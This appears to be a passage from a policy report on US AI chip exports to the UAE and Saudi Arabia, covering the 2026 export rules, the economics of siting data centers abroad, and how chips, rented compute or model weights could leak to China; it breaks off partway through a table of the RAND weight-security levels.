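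Saudi Arabia's plans center on Humain, a state-backed AI company launched the same week. Nvidia announced that Humain would build data centers of up to 500 megawatts over five years, starting with 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Five hundred megawatts is a tenth of the power planned for Abu Dhabi.

Some Republicans were also uneasy about the Emirati deal. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, called for "verifiable guardrails" because of G42's past ties to Chinese companies, as Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) reported. At the time, it was unclear whether the administration would stop Chinese developers from training models on American chips in the UAE.

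### Approvals and construction

Exports still needed licenses after the agreements, and approvals came slowly. In October 2025 the US approved exports to the UAE worth billions of dollars, but only for American companies such as Oracle. G42 said it had "gold-standard" security and could safely own the chips itself, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*.

G42 and Humain got their first large approvals in November 2025. Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reports that each could buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. For G42, this was about a third of its reported annual share. The chips would use roughly 70 megawatts.

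Construction has also been slow compared with the full plan. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt, $30 billion project whose American partners include OpenAI and Oracle. The two buildings completed by December 2026 will supply its first 200 megawatts, or 4 percent of the campus's planned capacity. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, the site was entering commissioning, when engineers test equipment before regular use, and preparations for the next phase had begun. Nagraj reported that G42's data center company was also about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt site in the emirate of Ajman.

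Chip deliveries are harder to trace than approvals. G42's chief executive said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring the first 200 megawatts online. The two finished buildings could power about 100,000 chips drawing 2 kilowatts each. Even if each chip had the computing power of three H100s, the total would be less than 2 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. So far, the Emirati agreement has moved far less compute than its supporters hoped or its critics feared. Under the UAE's revised plan, the remaining 4,800 megawatts may be spread across several sites instead of one.

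### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE into the export-control group that includes South Korea and many European countries. It cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) calls the rule a "meaningful liberalization".

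Countries in this group can normally buy AI chips without a license, but BIS kept the license requirement for the UAE and made an exception for named recipients. According to *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* in the Federal Register, the exception applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. Some of those on the list can also receive certain military, space and other sensitive goods under an existing license exception.

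| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | Other sensitive goods | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | no license | license exception available | none |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | no license | license exception available | none |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud company | no license | not included | April 6, 2027 |
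| MGX, a state-backed investment company | license, with favorable review | not included | – |
| Other companies | license, unless BIS approves them | not included, unless BIS approves them | – |

The rules are surprisingly generous to government agencies. The Emirati armed forces can receive AI chips indefinitely without a license, whereas G42, which has spent years negotiating security measures with Washington, has permission for nine months. The agencies' exemption does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors.

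BIS promises in the rule's explanatory text to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX for chips and servers bound for the UAE. MGX still needs licenses but can expect to get them. The promise does not add MGX to the approved list.

Restrictions on dangerous uses and users, such as weapons programs, still apply to everyone on the list. A company can apply to BIS to join the list. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which take part in ordinary license reviews, have no stated role.

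Approved companies benefit mainly from speed and certainty, because they no longer have to wait for BIS to judge each large order. However, BIS loses the chance to stop an order in advance. The savings in paperwork are small. BIS expects the wider license exceptions to reduce applications by only about 50 a year, which would save exporters a total of 25 hours and $950.

Unlike the Diffusion Rule, the July rule also doesn't require companies to keep any share of their compute at home, and it doesn't restrict the training of frontier models in the UAE. American companies could therefore use the campus for training. The reported limit of 500,000 chips a year comes from the agreement between the two governments, not the rule. Saudi Arabia gained nothing from the change, so Humain still needs licenses.

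### The dispute over the rule

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, set out her objections in an August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She pointed out that the UAE belongs to none of the four international groups that coordinate controls on arms, missile, chemical and nuclear technology. Past administrations had reserved the UAE's new status for members of such groups. She also described the UAE as a long-standing hub for illegally shipping controlled technology to China and the Middle East, and cited a Politico report that the White House had overruled warnings from Commerce Department staff.

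The missing memberships matter more for the military and other sensitive goods covered by the rule than for AI chips, which only named recipients can get freely. The UAE's record as a shipping hub matters more for chips, because the approved list limits who may receive them but cannot by itself prevent an approved recipient from passing them on.

Members of the House objected in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026) that BIS had given no evidence of a lower risk of diversion. The rule's text largely supports their objection. BIS calls the UAE a regional leader in export controls and mentions its export control officer there, but gives no figures on inspections or past diversion.

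Warren also alleges a conflict of interest. *New report reveals how the United Arab Emirates*, a report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic staff, says that officials and entities linked to the UAE invested half a billion dollars in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before the 2025 inauguration. The staff count at least ten later policy decisions that benefited the UAE. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Warren called the arrangement a "corrupt deal" in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026).

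Jacob Helberg, an undersecretary of state, had rejected a similar suggestion at a congressional hearing in February. He argued that the UAE had obtained nothing it would otherwise have been refused, because the United States wants to export AI chips. TNW notes that there has been no finding of improper conduct. If true, the allegation would explain why the administration approved the exports, but it would not show whether they are dangerous.

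Core42 replied that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security, and its chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, described some of the commentary as inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). G42 has made real concessions. It removed Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024, and it gave Microsoft a seat on its board and the right to audit its use of American technology.

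Helberg told the February hearing that G42 had also agreed to build a system that would let American officials check that nobody was using its clusters in breach of export rules. In April the State Department said only that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department did confirm that a separate controlled environment for American technology was already operating. Neither system appears in the July rule, so G42's approval doesn't formally depend on them.

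### G42's ownership deadline

G42 and Core42 must become US companies by April 6, 2027, or apply to BIS to keep their approved status, using the same 30-day procedure as a new applicant. The rule does not define a US company. A change of ownership might not be enough, because the approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

BIS does not explain the requirement in the rule, but American ownership would give Washington a claim to jurisdiction over G42 under the nationality principle. Washington could then give an American parent company orders that it could not easily enforce against an Emirati one.

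The deadline gives Washington some leverage, though only over future chips. If the approval lapsed, G42 would again need licenses for new deliveries, but it could keep running the chips it had already installed. The lapse would not affect the American companies on the list, which are due to receive about four fifths of the chips under the reported split.

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. According to TNW, another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment on confidential discussions. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake already own stakes in G42, but a majority sale would be a much larger step. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's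 brother.

If the sale went ahead, G42's chips would count as American in a count by owner but would still be in the UAE. How much control the new owners had would depend on the terms of the sale, including who appointed the managers and whether the Emirati shareholders kept a veto.

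## Whether building abroad adds computing power or moves it

If an American company has 100,000 chips and no electricity for them at home, a data center in Abu Dhabi gives it computing power it would otherwise lack. If the company could have run the same chips in Texas, building abroad changes only where they are. The outcome depends on whether American developers are short of power, chips or money. In late 2026 they were probably shorter of chips than of power, so someone else, usually in the United States, would have used most of the chips going to the Gulf. Growing chip production and resistance to data centers in the United States could reverse this by about 2028.

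### Why companies look abroad

The full Abu Dhabi campus would use more power than London uses on average, and few grids have that much to spare. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, citing the International Energy Agency and local reporting, put the wait to connect a new data center to the grid at one to three years in the United States as a whole, three years in California and up to seven in northern Virginia. Waits are longer in parts of Europe, reaching up to ten years in the Netherlands.

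New power plants also have to wait to connect to the grid. In 2024, developers of American power projects larger than 20 megawatts waited a median of 30 months for approval to connect, then needed another 35 months to start operating. That last stage took 11 months for projects completed in 2007.

Some of the delay comes from equipment shortages that faster approvals can't fix. Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity between long-distance lines and users, take more than two years to arrive in North America and sometimes five. Before the pandemic they took about one year. Manufacturers build each one to order, and only one American company makes the steel they need. Large gas turbines take two to three years or more, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest makers, has sold its output through 2028.

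Permits add to the wait because an American project may need the agreement of several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and local governments. In the UAE, officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first.

American developers have avoided much of this by building in welcoming states, often far from big cities, but that is getting harder. Legislators have proposed bills to block new data centers in Virginia, long a center of the industry, and in Georgia and Oklahoma, which used to regulate it lightly. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. Capital B reported that opponents complained of utility bills, water use and air pollution, and that the industry's only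 win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Developers can still go to other towns, but each rejection leaves them fewer good sites.

The Gulf also offers money. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) write in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* that Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, controls $1.5 trillion in sovereign wealth funds. The Baker Institute (2026) lists capital reserves, cheap electricity and committed political leaders among the region's strengths, but adds that the Iran war complicates this assessment.

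### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, built a financial model to find out which of these factors matters most to a company choosing a site. The model covers a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center in each of ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States.

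For each country, the model takes in

- the cost of chips, construction, electrical systems, cooling and on-site power;
- running costs, such as electricity, maintenance and staff;
- taxes and tax breaks;
- time to power, the time from a project's approval to its first running chips;
- revenue over twelve years, plus an estimate of what the data center would be worth afterwards.

The data center holds Nvidia GB200 chips, which it replaces every four years. It rents them out initially for $10 an hour and keeps them busy 70 percent of the time. The model discounts future income by about 6 percent a year after inflation, roughly what capital costs large technology companies. In the United States, the data center is worth about $10 billion over its life.

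| Change to the American data center | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, with 60 percent of it passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Tax deduction for equipment spread over several years | $61 million |
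| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

A year's delay costs more than doubling the price of electricity, because electricity comes to less than 5 percent of annual revenue in the model. Chips and other computing equipment account for most of the construction budget, and they cost about the same everywhere. Cheap power, land and labor therefore give a host country less of an advantage than its government might expect.

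Almost the whole cost of delay in the model comes from receiving money later. At a 6 percent discount rate, putting off $10 billion of value for a year reduces it by about $570 million, which is close to the model's figure. That is less than the data center's revenue at full capacity, which is nearly $200 million a month, or more than $2 billion a year, because the company still earns the revenue later and also buys the chips later.

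A company racing to build human-level AI loses more from waiting than deferred income, because late compute also delays the AI models that would help build the next ones. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe this effect, but discounting future income doesn't capture it, so the economic model probably understates how much a frontier developer would pay to go faster.

### How the UAE compares with the United States

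Time to power is about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The UAE ranks first for the value of the data center, 3.5 percent ahead of the United States. Finland, Canada and India fall just behind the United States, and Germany ranks last.

Small changes in construction speed would reorder the list. If American projects took nine months less, the United States would pass the UAE. If they took a year longer, it would drop to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Local opposition could cause such a drop, since a lawsuit or a lost vote can easily delay a project by a year. The UAE's position is no more secure, because the baseline figures leave out the Iran war.

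Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute the UAE's 3.5 percent lead largely to speed, but based on their own figures, speed seems to account for the smaller part. If a three-month delay costs $178 million, a two-month head start is worth a little over 1 percent of the data center's value. Most of the lead must come from something else, probably taxes or construction costs. The lead is also small compared with the uncertainty about demand. Revenue 5 percent higher than expected would raise the data center's value by 8.5 percent.

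*Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, found even less financial reason to prefer the UAE. It concluded that building and running a 100-megawatt data center costs about the same there as in the United States. The United States had cheaper energy, a better climate and an established industry, while the UAE had cheaper construction and faster permits. GovAI suggested that American companies might be going to the UAE for subsidies, for business opportunities tied to Emirati investment, or as a hedge against delays at home. But it did not model how long very large sites wait to connect to the grid, the most important factor in the Carnegie model.

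The Carnegie figures are tentative, as their authors stress. Much of the relevant data is private. The model assumes that a chip brings in the same revenue everywhere, although cloud prices in South Korea were 23 percent higher than elsewhere. It leaves out the early search for land and permits, and it assumes that the American site is in a favorable state like Texas. Because it discounts by whole years, some results change abruptly when spending moves from one year to the next. A delay that pushes chip purchases into the next year can even appear to save money.

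The timelines also involve a good deal of judgment. For the United States, Phillips-Robins and colleagues had start dates for 20 large projects. Projects that relied on power generated on site took an average of 13 months, and those that relied on the grid took 25. The researchers raised these figures to 18 and 30, because queues have lengthened and the sample may favor fast projects, and then averaged the two. They are less confident in the figures for other countries. The UAE estimate rests largely on one project, Stargate UAE.

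That project is roughly on schedule so far. Twenty-two months from its announcement in May 2025 would be March 2027, and its first two buildings were complete by December 2026. But this early progress doesn't show that all five gigawatts can be built quickly.

### How far on-site power can go

American developers can save a year or more by installing gas turbines or engines next to a data center and running the chips on them while they wait for a grid connection. The industry calls this power "behind the meter" because it never passes through the utility's meter. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that without it, American timelines would look more like Germany's.

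By one analyst firm's count, the developers of about 30 percent of planned American data centers expect to use on-site power. The operator of Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, for example, applied on January 11, 2025, to install ten gas turbines and had a permit eleven days later. The site's first phase was running about sixteen months after construction began. At Colossus in Tennessee, xAI used roughly 460 megawatts of turbines and started some of them before it had formal air permits.

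Powering data centers with their own gas turbines works well for a few hundred megawatts but gets harder above a gigawatt. Chips need constant power, so developers have to install spare turbines and often batteries. Few contractors have built plants that large. The electricity usually costs more than grid power. The turbines also pollute the air nearby, which gives opponents another reason to object. One gas plant for a Google data center in Texas could emit more carbon dioxide each year than San Francisco.

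Generating power on site can also mean waiting for turbines instead of a grid connection. Small turbines are still available fairly quickly, but supplies are tightening. Fuel cells arrive in three to four months at a much higher price. Solar panels with batteries are cheap and quick to make, but need a lot of land. Google is building a data center in Minnesota with 1.9 gigawatts of wind, solar and batteries on site, so large projects of this kind are at least possible.

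### When a chip abroad is an extra chip

Whether building abroad adds to total compute depends on the number of chips available (C), the number that sites at home can power (H), and the number that sites abroad can power (A). Without the foreign sites, companies can run the smaller of C and H. With them, companies can run the smaller of C and H + A. Building abroad adds the difference between these two amounts.

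Suppose American companies can buy five million chips in a year and could put 500,000 of them in the UAE.

| Chips that US sites can power | Running at home without exports | Running at home with exports | Running in the UAE | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 4 million | 4 million | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 4.8 million | 4.8 million | 4.5 million | 500,000 | 200,000 |
| 6 million | 5 million | 4.5 million | 500,000 | none |

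In the top row, a million chips would have had no power at home, so every chip sent to the UAE adds computing power. In the bottom row, American sites have room to spare, so every chip sent abroad would otherwise have run at one of them. In the middle row, 200,000 chips add computing power and 300,000 would otherwise have run in the United States.

A shortage of power often only delays a data center. Suppose a site in Texas could take the 500,000 chips, but six months later than Abu Dhabi. Over a four-year life, the chips in Abu Dhabi would do two million chip-years of work, but only the 250,000 chip-years from the first six months would be extra. For the other three and a half years, the Texas site would need other chips or stand empty. If chips stay scarce, seven eighths of the work in Abu Dhabi would otherwise have been done in Texas.

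A company deciding where to build has little reason to do this calculation. It wants its own chips running soon and at a good profit. If Abu Dhabi offers a slightly better return, the company may build there even when American sites have electricity available. The large number of companies that want to build in the Gulf is therefore weak evidence that building there adds computing power rather than moving it.

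### The chip shortage of late 2026

In August 2026 Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, forecast that revenue would grow about 70 percent in the company's next fiscal year, which ends in January 2028. Customers' forecasts implied that it would double, but Nvidia could not get enough parts. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, puts the unmet demand at more than $100 billion. Analysts expected revenue of about $411 billion in the current fiscal year, so the difference between 70 and 100 percent growth is about $123 billion.

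The shortage had eased only slightly by December. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that in November Nvidia raised its forecast for fiscal 2028 revenue growth to about 75 percent. On December 1, Kress said demand still exceeded supply, according to *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (EconoTimes, 2026).

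Memory chips are the main constraint. Kress expects the bottleneck to last at least until the end of the next fiscal year, according to 권 and 황's (2026) Korean account of the August call, *엔비디아 "내년 매출 70% 성장"…메모리 병목에도 AI 수요 자신*. Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and production capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mostly to secure memory for years ahead.

These figures support the argument Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy made in May 2025 that every major AI company was trying to buy every chip it could find, and that selling more to Gulf companies would take chips from American ones. If buyers want more chips than Nvidia can make, each chip sold to Abu Dhabi leaves one fewer for other buyers.

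The buyers who go without chips need not be American. In a worldwide shortage, all sites together could use more chips than exist, but American sites alone might not be able to use them all. The United States has received about 72 percent of AI compute since 2022. If buyers gave up chips in that proportion to supply the 500,000 a year that the UAE may reportedly import, American sites would lose about 360,000 and sites in other countries about 140,000. The American share of the loss could be higher, because the companies building in Abu Dhabi are mostly American and may be dividing a fixed allocation among their own sites.

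Nvidia's order book may also exaggerate the shortage. Some buyers wait up to a year for systems, so they have a reason to order early and ask for more than they can use. Requests for grid power are inflated too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, citing industry insiders, report that two thirds of data centers' requests disappear when developers have to pay for a place in line.

The best evidence that building abroad adds computing power comes from Microsoft. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview that the company's biggest problem was power and "not a compute glut". A company in that position would gain from a powered site anywhere. But if many American buyers had chips they could not plug in, they would probably slow their orders. Nvidia's data center revenue rose by 110 percent in the year to October 2026. Kerravala also reports that large cloud companies got Nvidia's newest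 system, Vera Rubin, into production in about a month, half the time its predecessor took, so they evidently had power ready for at least their latest chips.

The number of chips moving abroad is small so far. Amazon's cloud business alone is adding two million Nvidia chips, four times the UAE's reported annual limit. The two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi could hold about 100,000. Even if all of those came from American sites, the loss would be hard to notice in the national total, though it could still matter to a single developer waiting for a cluster.

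### Whether the United States could build enough alone

In 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argued that the United States did not need foreign energy. They considered its power problem largely regulatory and expected companies to find ways to build at home once officials sped up permits. If that failed, they preferred energy from allies such as Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway. They also feared a race to the bottom, in which each American developer felt it had to use cheap Gulf energy and capital because its competitors did.

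A year later, the same two researchers and Teddy Tawil wrote in *The Compute Coalition* that the United States "cannot build the AI future alone". They were addressing a larger task than before, the infrastructure for the whole world's AI through 2030, so this doesn't reverse their earlier position. They still want only a limited role for the Gulf, within a wider coalition of democracies.

Their argument about power is strong for the late 2020s. AI data centers will probably need more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, according to an Epoch AI estimate they cite. If the United States kept three quarters of AI compute, it would need about 75 gigawatts. By another estimate, the country added only about 50 gigawatts of round-the-clock power between 2000 and 2023.

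But the country has begun to build faster. It added nearly 40 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024, although solar panels produce far less than their full capacity on average. Texas connects new power plants in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere, because it lets them connect before all grid upgrades are finished and orders them to cut output when lines are overloaded.

Data centers could also fit into the existing grid if they used less power at peak times. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the European Union could take on 110 gigawatts of new data centers if the centers cut their demand 1 percent of the time. On-site batteries could cover short interruptions, and operators could move some work to other regions or hours. No one has yet shown that this works at that scale.

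So the 2025 essay was probably right that regulation explains much of the delay, but it gave too little weight to equipment and politics. Faster permits do not increase the supply of electrical transformers, and officials who speed up permits against local voters' wishes may lose the next election.

Some demand for computing will go abroad whatever happens to the American electricity supply. Privacy and data laws require certain work to stay inside a country, and robots or live translation may need a data center nearby. A site that serves such customers can be worth building even when it uses chips that would otherwise go to American data centers. But a data center in the Gulf is too far from most of Asia to serve users there quickly, and it does not satisfy another country's requirement that its citizens' data stay within its borders.

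The Gulf could also supply only a small part of what the world will need. A five-gigawatt campus running nonstop would use about 44 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. That is 1 percent of what the United States generated in 2023, but more than 5 percent of the roughly 800 terawatt-hours generated by all six Gulf monarchies. If finished by 2030, the campus would meet about a twentieth of the expected worldwide demand from AI.

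The balance between chips and power could change before then. Nvidia is paying suppliers to expand, and *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reports that six of them will add capacity from 2027 through 2028. These deals cover packaging, testing and components other than memory, so memory could remain short for longer. If memory makers also catch up while turbines are sold out and towns keep voting against data centers, American companies could have more chips than they can install at home, and foreign sites would then add compute.

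Because a data center takes about two years to build, companies and governments have to choose sites for 2028 before they know which shortage they will face. They can wait until much later to decide where to send the chips. A data center in Abu Dhabi that has power but no chips is a useful backup if American construction stalls, and it doesn't reduce the supply of chips elsewhere until someone fills it. But its owners may not agree to leave it empty, since each month of waiting costs them money.

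### Gulf money and matching investment

The UAE's promise of matching investment in American data centers doesn't settle the problem. It would give each chip in Abu Dhabi a counterpart in the United States, but the American data centers would also need chips and power.

In the bottom row of the table above, American sites could power six million chips, but companies could buy only five million. An Emirati-financed site in the United States with power for another 500,000 would raise that capacity to 6.5 million, but companies would still have only five million chips, 500,000 of them in the UAE. If American developers are instead short of power, a matching site helps only if it brings electricity that no other project would have obtained. Otherwise it competes with other projects for the same grid connections and transformers.

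Matching investment would clearly add compute if money were the scarce input. Suppose American developers could obtain five million chips and power them all at home, but could afford only four million. An Emirati investor who paid for 500,000 in Texas and 500,000 in Abu Dhabi would raise the total to five million, with half the increase in the United States.

AI companies need outside money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Morgan Stanley forecast that the world will spend $2.9 trillion on data centers through 2029, of which the largest cloud companies can pay about $1.4 trillion from their own cash flow. Lenders and investors will have to provide the rest. Gulf funds are among the few that can invest very large sums quickly, but there are others, such as Norway's government pension fund, which is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's main sovereign wealth fund.

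A shortage of money does not seem to be limiting chip production for now. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders. It had unmet orders, so it would probably have used that money to make more chips if it could have done so immediately.

Some of the matching investment might also have come without the agreement. MGX was already backing OpenAI's Stargate project in the United States before May 2025. If such projects count toward the promise, Washington exchanged chips partly for investment that the UAE already wanted to make. The New Lines Institute (2026), which favors close cooperation with the UAE, noted that neither chip supplies nor investment in American data centers was certain in the long term.

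Ownership also affects the result. During a shortage, chips that G42 buys are a clearer loss of American compute than chips that American companies put in Abu Dhabi, because G42's purchases lower the American share by owner as well as by location. An Emirati-owned site in Texas would not restore the American share by owner.

Emirati money would add more compute if it paid for what is in short supply. A long-term commitment to buy memory could persuade manufacturers to build factories they would otherwise consider too risky. Money for new power plants, transformer factories or transmission lines would let American sites run more chips. But the published promise concerns the size of data centers, which developers are already willing to build when they can get chips and power.

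## How capability could leak to rivals through a partner

A data center in Abu Dhabi helps China only if something gets from it to a Chinese company or government agency. This could be the chips, remote access to them, a model's weights, or the know-how to build the next model. Most of the public evidence concerns chips, but stolen weights could do the most damage as AI approaches human level. China can also get all four without any foreign site, so the risk of offshoring is only the additional leakage through a partner.

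### Smuggled chips

A country that smuggles in chips can use them for any purpose, including weapons research, and Washington cannot cut off its access to them. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is roughly three quarters of the compute that Chinese companies were known to own at the end of 2025.

The largest known case involves an American server maker, Super Micro Computer. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the company, including its co-founder, with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of AI technology to China, as Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, this would be about 60,000 chips, nearly twice as many as G42 could buy under its first large approval. Prosecutors did not charge the company, which said it had cooperated.

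On December 8, prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Sam Shao, to the case. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), they allege that he used his companies to hide orders for customers in China, some of whom had ties to the Chinese military. They also allege that those involved in the scheme used replica servers to pass American inspections after the real ones had left for China.

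In these cases, the foreign companies were mostly just named as buyers or used as transit points. In another case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that three people bought servers from a California company in the names of Thai firms, intending to send the servers to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes alleged routes that used seemingly legitimate companies, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabeled goods.

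Taking chips out of a large working data center would be harder, because the operator and its customers would soon notice missing machines. An owner like G42 would also risk losing a reported allocation of 100,000 chips a year if it let 1,000 go to China, whereas a trading company set up for a single deal has little to lose. So a chip at the Abu Dhabi campus is probably less likely to be smuggled than one sold to a small buyer.

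The July 2026 rule lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, receive chips without a license, and American inspectors may find it hard to check a military site. Resale is another weak point. If operators in the UAE replaced their chips every four years, they could eventually be selling hundreds of thousands of used ones a year. American export rules would still apply to those sales, but BIS would have many more buyers to watch.

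The existing safeguards are customer checks by exporters, inspections by BIS, and Nvidia's refusal to supply companies it distrusts. If the allegation about replica servers is true, counting machines is not enough, which is one argument for requiring chips that can verify their location.

### Rented chips

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia, for example, can send its data there, train a model and download the finished weights. While the rental lasts, this is nearly as good as owning the chips. But the operator can keep records and end the service at any time, so rented chips are less useful for secret military work or in a crisis.

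For years, companies could legally rent out computing capacity over the internet without an export license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules did not cover this, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Selling chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary did require a license, as BIS confirmed in guidance in May 2026, but a nearby data center could rent the subsidiary the same chips without one.

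Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia, and American officials suspect it of also diverting chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025, into possible false declarations about server purchases. Legally renting out computing power can provide cover for smuggling, because a company with many Chinese customers has a plausible reason to order thousands of chips.

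### The November 2026 rule on remote access

On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also covers data centers serving companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries. BIS decides applications case by case.

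Compute becomes significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in the Diffusion Rule. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s,

or about 250 newer chips if each has the computing power of three H100s. Chinese customers would reach it with a quarter of 1 percent of the chips that the two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi could hold.

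A company with 760 H100s could not train a 2026 frontier model in a reasonable time, but it could still train a useful one. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have roughly the same arithmetic power as H100s. The same run would take about five months on 760 H100s.

The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones that share their work, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese company might therefore stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. It could not easily train one large model that way, but it could run experiments or serve customers.

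The rule also covers data centers that take on Chinese customers after their chips arrive. Operators already providing significant compute to such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue providing it without one, they "face future export restrictions". This threat matters most to operators that want to keep buying American chips.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose what products or videos to show people, are exempt. This could become a large gap, because a social media company may need thousands of chips for recommendations and be tempted to use some of them for language models. To prevent this, the operator would have to know both who its customer was and what the customer was doing with the chips.

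A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt as long as they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The UAE is not on the list, but the license requirement for serving Chinese companies applies to data centers in any foreign country, including those in Abu Dhabi.

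Foreign data centers that rent chips to Chinese companies may now face stricter rules than American ones. The new requirement covers exports and transfers abroad, so it does not seem to apply to a data center in Texas that buys its chips in the United States and rents them to a Chinese company. The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access more broadly.

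Much will depend on how the rule is enforced. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. But BIS, which is part of the Commerce Department, has to apply it. In November the Treasury secretary complained that Commerce had been late to restrict chip sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, ABC News reported. Washington could be just as lenient with a partner it didn't want to offend, although BIS says it will consider import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion.

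### Stolen weights

Nobody can take back a stolen copy of a frontier model's weights. In 2026 the damage would be limited, because the stolen model would be out of date within months. Theft of a human-level model could do more lasting damage, because the thief could use the model to help build its successor.

A thief would also need chips to run a stolen model, so smuggling makes theft more valuable. Under the middle assumptions used earlier for human-level AI, each newer chip supports two AI workers. The 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers may have brought into China equal about 220,000 newer chips, which could run roughly 440,000 AI workers.

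*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it would probably stop. These levels are the usual way to describe how well a developer protects its weights.

| Security level | Attackers it would probably stop | Budget for one attack, up to |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | $10,000 |
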